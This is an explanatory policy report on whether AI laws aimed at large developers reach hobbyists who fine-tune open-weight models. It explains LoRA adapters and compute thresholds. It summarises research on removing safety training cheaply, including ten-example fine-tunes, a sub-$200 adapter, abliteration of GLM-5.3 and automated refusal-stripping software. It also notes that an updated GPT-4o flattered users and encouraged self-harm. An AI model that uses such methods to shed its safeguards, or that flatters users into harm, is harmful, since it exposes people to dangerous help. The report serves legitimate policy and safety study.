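# Whether AI rules aimed at large developers can reach individual fine-tuners

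## What does an individual fine-tuner do, and what would it mean for a rule to reach one?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. A company trains it, usually at great expense, and publishes the result. A private person with a desktop computer can then retrain a copy so that it writes in a new style, knows more about some trade, or no longer refuses dangerous requests. Recent AI laws put their main duties on the company. Whether they can also affect what the private person does depends partly on how the laws are written and partly on who can find that person, and both depend on how the retraining works.

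### Weights and safety training

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as passing information through layers of connected nodes, where each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

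Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no tendency to refuse requests. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are a typical case. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained them to refuse certain unsafe requests and filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models as following the company's safety policies "by default".

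The model's refusals depend on the same numbers that everyone can download, and further training can change those numbers again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters shipped alongside the model are even weaker, since anyone who runs the model can switch them off. The paper also illustrates how much control a developer loses by releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because every copy keeps working whatever OpenAI later decides.

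### How an adapter works

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and produces a second file as big as the first. The Microsoft paper *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and produces a small add-on file called an adapter.

Take a single weight matrix, a table of numbers by which one layer of the model multiplies its input. Call it W, and suppose it has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so 67,108,864 weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and trains two thin matrices next to it: A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns. The product BA is again 8,192 by 8,192, so it can be added to W. For an input x, the layer used to compute Wx. Now it computes

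Wx + BAx

and nothing in W has moved. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies the second term.) Together A and B contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, which is 0.4% of the 67 million in W.

The number 16 is the adapter's rank, which the person training it chooses. A reduces the 8,192 input values to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192, which limits the changes the adapter can make. Hu and colleagues guessed that such a limited adapter would still work well, because the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is usually much simpler than the model itself. Their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two could be enough, and across the four model families they tested, the method did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. Training starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original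 at first and changes only in response to the new examples.

The trained share of the whole model can be even smaller than 0.4%, because the maker can leave most matrices unchanged. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and put adapters on only two kinds of matrix, which cut the file saved for each version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions and their shared base model would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

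Hardware needs fall too, though less. Training software stores running statistics for every weight it adjusts but none for frozen weights, so memory use for GPT-3 dropped from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. That was still far beyond any hobbyist's hardware, because the frozen model itself has to fit in memory. Smaller models need less memory, and so do quantised ones, which store each weight in fewer bits. At four bits a weight, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks to about 35 gigabytes, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning at that scale as feasible on consumer hardware. The chip maker AMD publishes a tutorial for fine-tuning on its Radeon graphics cards, with a script for the smaller gpt-oss model. Tether Data's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* reports successful training on smartphones.

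Two features of adapters matter for any rule about sharing them. First, an adapter contains only changes to the original developer's weights, not the weights themselves, which the recipient gets from the official source. Second, an adapter's maker can merge it into the model by computing W + BA once, then publish the result as what looks like an ordinary full-sized model. A rule written around adapter files would miss the merged model, even though it behaves the same as the original model with the adapter applied.

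### Who fine-tunes, and why

Most of what individuals do with these tools is mundane. *Fine-tuning an LLM on my blog posts* describes using a Mac to train Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on the writer's own posts. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models on a basic Desktop PC* describes training a very small model to answer in a fixed template, which took ten minutes and fifty examples, without a usable graphics card. Researchers fine-tune models too, and Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) shows them how to train an adapter on a cloud service, download it and run it on the university's machines. Small firms want a model specialized in their field. They also want to keep proprietary data on systems they control, as Hedlin (2026) notes of businesses generally in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

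Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, group all these people with large companies as "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies a model someone else built. They argue that society needs downstream developers because the original developer lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt its model to every hospital and law office.

Model counts give only a rough idea of how many individual fine-tuners there are, because one enthusiast may upload hundreds of models and others, like the blogger with the Mac, may upload none. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest model hub (a website that hosts models and adapters for download), reported 13 million users and more than two million public models. In March 2026 it counted over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, and by August Alibaba put the figure above 300,000, according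 to Fortune (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the hub's most downloaded models, those from users with no affiliation rose from 17% of downloads in the years to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. Some of those users only repackage models to run on smaller machines, but models made with adapters and similar lightweight methods also rose over the period, from under 1% of downloads to almost 9%.

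Some people fine-tune models for abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Those thousands are a small fraction of the two million public models, but a single popular model can serve many users. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that this was partly because it is hard to prove that a given modification caused a given injury. The evidence of harm is now strong for sexual images but thinner for text models.

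### Losing safeguards on purpose and by accident

Some people remove a model's safeguards for good reasons, so removal alone does not identify an abuser. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI itself trained deliberately harmful versions, which it kept private, to learn what an attacker might get out of the model. Removing safeguards is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing.

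Other fine-tuners weaken safeguards without meaning to. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public fine-tunes of two small models against the original developers' versions. Safety scores fell by 4.9 percentage points on average in the Llama family but did not fall in the Qwen family, where the main fault was refusing harmless requests.

The Llama figure includes Meta's raw base model, which is not a fine-tune and has the worst score of the eight models. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points, and a single model accounts for most of that. A version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost 1.9 points, while a version tuned for writing code lost 3.1. One fine-tune scored as safer than the original. On this evidence, nobody could infer a maker's intent from a model's safety score.

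Arazzi and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they started from base models, which had never learned to refuse. When they trained adapters on harmless professional material, such as medical and legal text, harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% when they mixed safety examples into the same training data. A careless maker can therefore produce an unsafe adapter by leaving out the safety examples, without removing any existing safeguards, and whoever downloads it gets no warning of the omission.

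A lawmaker could ban intentionally removing safeguards, but that would not cover people who remove them through carelessness. A ban on publishing any model that has lost its safeguards would cover them, including hobbyists who don't know that anything went wrong and, in most cases, have no way to test for it.

### Why lawmakers start with large developers

Aiming at the companies is a reasonable choice because they are few, rich and easy to identify. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain. The companies can pay for testing, and fines can deter them. They also have registered offices, named executives and a strong commercial reason to put their names on what they release. Williams and colleagues call them a sensible starting point because they are generally well resourced and able to take effective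 measures.

Many laws identify large developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This works because large training runs are expensive. But fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to figures that Williams and colleagues quote, and training an adapter on fifty examples costs almost nothing.

The weak point is that the company's duties apply to the model as released. A developer can test it, train it to refuse and document all of this properly, and a stranger can then undo the refusals in an evening. Williams and colleagues think this gap could undermine the rules on the original developers. Extending those rules to everyone who modifies a model would close the gap in law, but it would also give regulators many more people to watch. Williams and colleagues expect that some of these people would give up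 useful work because compliance costs too much, while others would ignore the rules because they thought enforcement unlikely. The second group would presumably include most of the people the rules were meant for.

### Four tests of reach

"The law applies to fine-tuners" can mean that the law passes any of four tests, and a law can pass one while failing the other three.

- Coverage: the rule places a duty or a prohibition on the individual, for what that individual does.
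- Identification: an authority can connect an altered model to a particular human being.
- Penalty: a court or regulator can impose a sanction on that person, and the sanction takes effect.
- Behaviour: because of the rule, people train, share or use altered models differently.

Someone might fine-tune a model at home to remove its refusals and upload the adapter under a pseudonym. A law that covers only companies above a compute threshold would not apply to this person. If the law does apply, investigators need a name, and the hub may have only an email address. If they find that the uploader is a student in another country, a fine set as a share of worldwide turnover would have little effect because the student has no turnover, and a foreign court may decline to help. If the student had never uploaded anything, the authorities would most likely not know there was anyone to look for.

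Whether a rule changes behaviour is the most important of the four tests, and a rule can pass the other three and still fail it. Authorities may find and punish one uploader while copies of the adapter circulate and ten other people post replacements. The number of convictions is therefore weak evidence of changed behaviour. Better evidence would be that altered models became scarcer or harder to find, or that fewer people used them. It also matters whose behaviour changes, because a rule that stops hobbyists but not abusers benefits no one.

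A rule can also pass the behaviour test while failing the others. With this indirect reach, the law places duties on the original developer or on an intermediary (a firm whose service the individual needs or uses), and the individual acts differently as a result, without anyone having to identify them. A developer might have to make its model harder to retrain, a hub might have to take down certain adapters, or a payment company might have to stop serving the sites that sell them.

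How far this can go depends on how many firms stand between a person and an altered model. The researcher who follows Stanford's guide depends on a cloud company, which has a customer account and could refuse the job. The blogger with the Mac needed a firm only to download the original model, then trained it alone. Distribution looks more promising because so much of it runs through one site, Hugging Face, which reports that its 200 most popular models account for almost half of all downloads there. But a 35-megabyte adapter is only about the size of a few photographs and can be shared in the same ways, so a duty on the hub would do more to stop strangers from finding it than to stop its maker from sharing it.

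## Do the laws now in force cover a person who trains an adapter?

The laws now in force cover almost no individual fine-tuners. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. New York has passed a similar law to California's, the RAISE Act, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. None of the three exempts private individuals as such. Hobbyists fall outside these laws mostly because regulators and legislators used training compute to decide who counts as a developer, and training an adapter takes very little compute.

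### Who counts as a provider in the European Union

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording after the changes of July 2026. Under Article 3, a provider can be a "natural or legal person" (an individual or an organisation) who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it.

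Uploading a model to a hub can count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a first upload to a public hub for download in the Union. The uploader, not the hub, is then the provider. This applies wherever the uploader is located, so a student in Brazil whose model Europeans can download is in the same position as a student in Belgium.

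Both students may also fall outside the Act under another definition, which counts supplying a model only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply can be commercial, for instance when a company releases a model to attract customers. The Commission refers readers to case-by-case assessment and to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. The 2022 edition considers how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and it treats occasional supply by hobbyists as normally falling outside a business context. A person who uploads one adapter for fun is therefore probably outside the Act, whatever the adapter does, but someone who uploads new adapters every week and takes paid commissions probably isn't. The position is unclear for the many people in between, such as those with a donation button but no business.

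Training an adapter and keeping it at home is easier to classify. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It also exempts people who use an AI system in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from their duties as users. The second exemption covers only users, so a person who publishes an adapter can't rely on it.

Article 2 also has an open-source exclusion, but it applies to AI "systems", not models. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and a bare adapter has no such components. Open-source models have a separate, narrower exemption, which removes some of a provider's duties without changing who is a provider.

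### The one-third test

A fine-tuner starts from somebody else's model, so it also matters whether the altered version is a new model with a new provider. Recital 97 accepts that people can fine-tune models "into new models", but no article of the Act sets out when this happens. In the 2025 guidelines the Commission supplied an answer. It treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.)

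The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The Commission generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

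Suppose an enthusiast trains an adapter for a model with 70 billion weights, using ten million tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 75 novels.) A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations

If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives

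6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of that, about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is 500,000 times what the adapter took. Both calculations multiply by six and by 70 billion, so only the amount of text differs. The enthusiast would need to train on five trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Hardware that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would finish the adapter in about a day and reach the threshold in about 1,300 years. This estimate overstates the adapter's compute, because training an adapter skips the calculations needed to update the frozen weights.

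The fixed threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is much lower, at about 3 × 10^22, but still some 8,000 times the adapter's compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the figure in an earlier draft as 3 × 10^21, around 700 times the adapter's compute. Lowering the threshold further wouldn't help much, because an adapter that removes refusals takes no more compute than one that imitates a blogger's prose style. A threshold low enough to cover the first would cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes anything.

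Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) raises the possibility that one person's successive modifications might be counted together toward the threshold, which the guidelines leave open. A company that keeps retraining the same model should probably track the total, but the enthusiast would have to train half a million adapters to reach the threshold.

Hobbyists often merge existing models into new ones by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Under the annex to the guidelines, a merged model's cumulative total includes the compute that went into all the weights combined in it. If this rule also applied to the one-third test, a hobbyist who merged two similar models might be treated as having used as much compute as a large company. The Commission wrote the rule to determine whether a model reaches the systemic-risk level. Applying it to the hobbyist would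 be odd, but the guidelines do not clearly prevent it.

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes its test for when a modifier becomes a provider as "primarily forward-looking" and accepts that few modifications may meet it at present. In an FAQ, it goes further and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This clearly benefits the blogger training a model on old posts, and the Commission presents it as a benefit because most people can then build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

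### Whether removing safeguards is a "significant change"

Compute is a poor measure of how an adapter affects a model's safeguards, which can be removed for under $200. But under the guidelines, compute is only an indicator of whether a change is significant, which is the standard that applies. A regulator might argue that an adapter that removes a model's refusals significantly changes the model's systemic risk, however little the adapter cost to train.

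This argument has some merit. A model that helps with a dangerous request is more dangerous, in any ordinary sense, than one that refuses. The guidelines are not binding, and they call for individual assessment.

But the argument fits badly with how the Commission treats safeguards elsewhere in the same document. A developer whose model crosses the 10^25 line may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. It considers that a model with safeguards "still poses systemic risks" which the developer must keep managing. If adding refusals does not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, it is hard to claim that removing them creates a new systemic risk, because the model already had the dangerous capability.

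The Commission's reason for placing duties on modifiers also does not fit the removal of refusals. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the risk in ways that the original provider could not reasonably foresee, but anyone who releases open weights can foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals.

None of this is conclusive. The passage about safeguards concerns a different question, which is which original models are subject to the strictest rules. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and removing refusals plausibly makes those worse. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer. Still, a regulator relying on this argument would be going against its own published guidance.

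The argument would not apply to many open-weight models, because they would have no recognised systemic risk for an adapter to change. The 70-billion-weight model in the example took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it would not be recognised as having such risk unless the Commission had classified it that way for some other reason. The argument would be stronger for an adapter that taught the model something dangerous it did not already know, because the regulator could then point to a change in capabilities.

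### What a hobbyist would have to do as a provider

If the regulator won, recital 109 would still limit the adapter maker's duties to the modification. The exemptions would remove most of those duties if the maker released the result under a free and open-source licence and the original was not a systemic-risk model. The maker would not have to write technical documentation or prepare information for firms that use the model. A maker outside the Union would not have to appoint a representative there.

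Only the duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data would remain. So a person who had trained a model to answer dangerous requests would have to describe the examples used and respect the rights of whoever wrote them. Complying might help an investigator, but it would not make the model safer.

The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The modified model's new provider would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. No hobbyist could realistically do all this, and a person who had deliberately removed the model's refusals could hardly promise to reduce the resulting risk without restoring them. In practice the rules would forbid publication, which is a severe result to base on a contested reading of non-binding guidelines.

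### Routes that do not depend on compute

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* identifies six ways to become a provider under the AI Act, some of which, including branding, have no compute threshold. The Act already makes a firm responsible for a high-risk AI system it puts its own name on, and Hacker and Holweg would apply the same logic to general-purpose models. Orrick likewise suggests that a modifier who releases a model under its own name may be responsible for it, even below the one-third compute threshold.

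On a model hub, nearly every fine-tune appears next to its uploader's username, so this reading could in theory cover many people. But it conflicts with the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. Hacker and Holweg also think a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" would be enough to avoid it, and such names are already common among hobbyists.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a person who modifies an existing system may also become its new provider if the change makes it high-risk. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so someone who adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants and supplies it to employers could have substantial duties after a few minutes of training. These rules have little to do with whether a model refuses harmful requests. Hacker and Holweg give the example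 of an organisation that fine-tunes a model on hate speech. The resulting chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the high-risk rules don't apply, and unless the fine-tuner counts as a new model provider, nobody has to assess or reduce the added risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the newest rule that can reach individuals, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. It has no compute threshold, and the Act's open-source exclusion does not apply to it. An individual who builds an image model into a "nudifying" app and offers it commercially is clearly covered.

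The ban less clearly covers a person who uploads only the adapter, because it applies to systems and the uploader could argue that an adapter is merely a component. A person who downloads the adapter is even harder to cover, because the Act's definition of a deployer (a user with duties) excludes personal non-professional use. A prosecutor might argue that someone who assembles a system at home has "put it into service", since that definition includes supply for one's own use and does not require commercial activity. But a provider must also do this under a name or trademark, which may not fit someone running software alone at home. Criminal law can still apply to the images.

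### California and New York

SB 53 has a much higher threshold than the European rules, and its wording deals more directly with people who build on others' models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which applies to "frontier developers" and defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training the 70-billion-weight model in the example took about a sixteenth of that compute, so it is not a frontier model, and SB 53 would place no duties on even its original developer for releasing it.

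For larger models, it matters that the law counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes this cumulative measure. If a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a model and releases the weights, and a hobbyist then adds an adapter, the total is still above 10^26, so the altered model is arguably a frontier model too. If this were the only test, everyone who fine-tuned that model might be a frontier developer.

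The definition of a developer prevents this. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The hobbyist did not use the company's compute, so the original run does not count toward the hobbyist's threshold, even though it is part of the model's total. Someone who had no part in the original training can therefore become a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 operations on further training, about 24 million times the compute used for the example adapter.

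The heavier duties also depend on revenue. Only a "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with its affiliates, has to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Even an individual who met the compute threshold would have only these lighter duties.

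California's legislators deliberately left small developers out. They wrote in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they also chose not to make the original developer liable for what others do with its model. Even SB 1047, the broader Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

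New York's amended RAISE Act closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act has the same categories of frontier developer and large frontier developer as California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

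When Hochul signed New York's original bill, her memorandum described an agreed provision for incidents involving a frontier model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memorandum as saying that the original developer, in reporting such an incident, may describe the limits of its own knowledge. Officials plainly expected outsiders to alter these models and sometimes cause harm with them, but the provision does not require the outsider to report anything.

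The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could clarify how developers should handle modified models, but the legislature would almost certainly have to change the act's definitions to cover a person who trains adapters.

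### Judging a modification by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the compute threshold and add a second test. Anyone who modifies a model would also carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong, using engineers' methods for finding product faults. Modifiers would become providers if they crossed the one-third threshold or found that their change creates major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning a chatbot on a small set of conspiracy theories might not, even if it took only minutes.

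One stricter rule that was considered would treat every fine-tune as substantial until its maker had tested it thoroughly. This option fits the evidence best, since even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but many small developers couldn't afford the testing. The consequence scan is meant to be cheaper, because the modifier mainly has to think about the data and the intended use.

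The person who trains an adapter also carries out the scan. If the adapter is designed to remove refusals, that person knows its purpose, and any honest scan would identify the risk. But someone who intends to publish a harmful model has no reason to do the scan honestly, and a careless hobbyist who left out the safety examples may not notice anything to report.

A regulator could instead measure behaviour by putting the same questions to the original model and the modified one, then comparing their overall scores or individual answers. This would also detect accidental damage, and it would work as well on a merged model as on a separate adapter. The threshold would be hard to set because every useful fine-tune changes behaviour, so the regulator would have to decide which changes matter and how large they must be. A threshold based on Han and Takahashi's safety scores, for instance, could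 cover the maker of the coding model but miss the person who had deliberately removed refusals.

People can estimate compute before they start training, and outsiders can often check the estimate, but compute is close to useless for telling a harmful adapter from a harmless one. California's legislators valued both predictability and verifiability. When the state's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, it must consider whether people can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether others can verify it. A behavioural test gives people little advance notice, because nobody knows how a fine-tune will behave until it exists, and a consequence scan is hard for others to verify.

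### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds from the opposite direction. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, they argue that regulators should focus on large frontier companies rather than individual models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how a company works as a whole, including how it secures its models and uses them internally, and that one model's training compute is a poor guide to this. SB 53's revenue threshold partly follows this approach.

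This is a good argument about companies that keep their models on their own servers. Rules about such a company's conduct can keep working after release because it still controls the weights. For an open-weight model, an entity-based rule could cover the decision to publish, but not a hobbyist with no research budget who later downloads the model.

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worry that the law misses people like that hobbyist. They would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers rather than regulate every fine-tuner. If a limited group of modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, they would add obligations for that group, which might include testing for new dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. One practical obstacle they point out is that modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to identify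 the risks they have created.

A legislator could accept both arguments, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with risks that arise inside a few companies, while Williams and colleagues are concerned with what happens after a model leaves those companies. The legislator could regulate large companies as entities and write a separate, narrow rule for people who publish models with their safeguards removed. But a legislator cannot reasonably expect a carefully set threshold to make a rule for billion-dollar companies cover hobbyists too.

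No regulator appears to have taken action against a modifier under any of these laws, though an early inquiry might not be public. The laws are too new for this to mean much. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's law does not take effect until January (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a student with no turnover could in theory be fined up to €15 million. The Commission would first have to show that the student was a provider.

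## How cheaply can safety training be removed, and what can the altered model do?

Compute thresholds leave out nearly everyone who trains an adapter. How much that matters depends on who can afford to remove a model's safety training and what the altered model can do. Removal was already cheap in 2023 and now costs almost nothing. The altered model's capabilities come mostly from its original developer's training, and open-weight models have become much more capable since 2023.

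### The 2023 experiments

Two teams published the best-known early results in October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They gave the model 330 requests that its developer's rules prohibited and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers that got the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% afterwards.

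GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that OpenAI runs on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune for a fee. The team also tested an open-weight model, the version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion weights. Its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty. An answer that complied with a request but gave the user nothing useful would not count toward this rate.

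*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes an adapter trained on a single graphics processor for the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion weights. The total budget, including producing the training data, was under $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). On two tests of general ability, the altered model scored one percentage point higher than the original.

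The 95% figure overstates how strong the original safeguards were. On a different set of harmful requests, a simple prompting trick lowered the refusal rates of the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%. The adapter made compliance reliable, but people could already often get the original models to comply by rewording their requests.

Qi and colleagues pointed out that developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, yet a hundred or fewer were enough to undo most of it. They took this as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially.

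### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do not seem harder to alter. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reported that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models, without making its answers worse. OpenAI brought the refusal rate of its own gpt-oss model close to 0% while keeping its scores on general tests. But OpenAI used its in-house training system, so its result is little evidence of what the same change would cost an outsider.

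The best evidence about ordinary users comes from tests that the Financial Times and the safety group Alice ran in May 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. The article gives no price, but ten minutes on a computer the user already owns costs little more than the electricity. The developer of the free software that the Financial Times used said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

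Since 2023, the drop in the skill needed to remove safety training has probably mattered more than the drop in cost. Lermen's team had to know how to prepare data and train a model, and $200 was never much of an obstacle for people who could do that. Free software now automates most of that work. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the process used to take time and deep expertise but became "dramatically more accessible" within a few months of 2026.

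GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a more worrying case because it is so capable. It was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, researchers at Anthropic published tests of a version whose refusals they had removed. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original scored about 90% on three public tests of refusal, while the altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. (Abliteration is an informal name for removing refusals by editing a model's weights directly.) Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but the finding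 agrees with everyone else's.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests. For every model, at least one alteration produced a score above 0.74, even though the researchers counted only altered models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge. Five of the 21 were versions that other researchers had hardened, mostly against this kind of tampering.

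These results are worst cases, because the team tried many variations of each kind of alteration on each model and reported the most harmful. A casual user would often end up with a less harmful model. The 21 models are also small, with at most about 8 billion weights, although the results for Llama 3.3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that larger models are no safer.

Researchers used different tests, so these figures do not show whether safety training was slightly harder to remove from GLM-5.3 than from Llama 2-Chat. Any difference would be too small to matter in practice. Size is a more serious obstacle, because the largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer and an individual would have to rent hardware to alter one. But once one person has altered a model, others can download it. The developer of the software in the May story counted 13 million downloads of models altered with it, and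 most of the people who downloaded them presumably never altered a model themselves.

### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat on ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to between 12% and 19% for Llama 2-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than its others.

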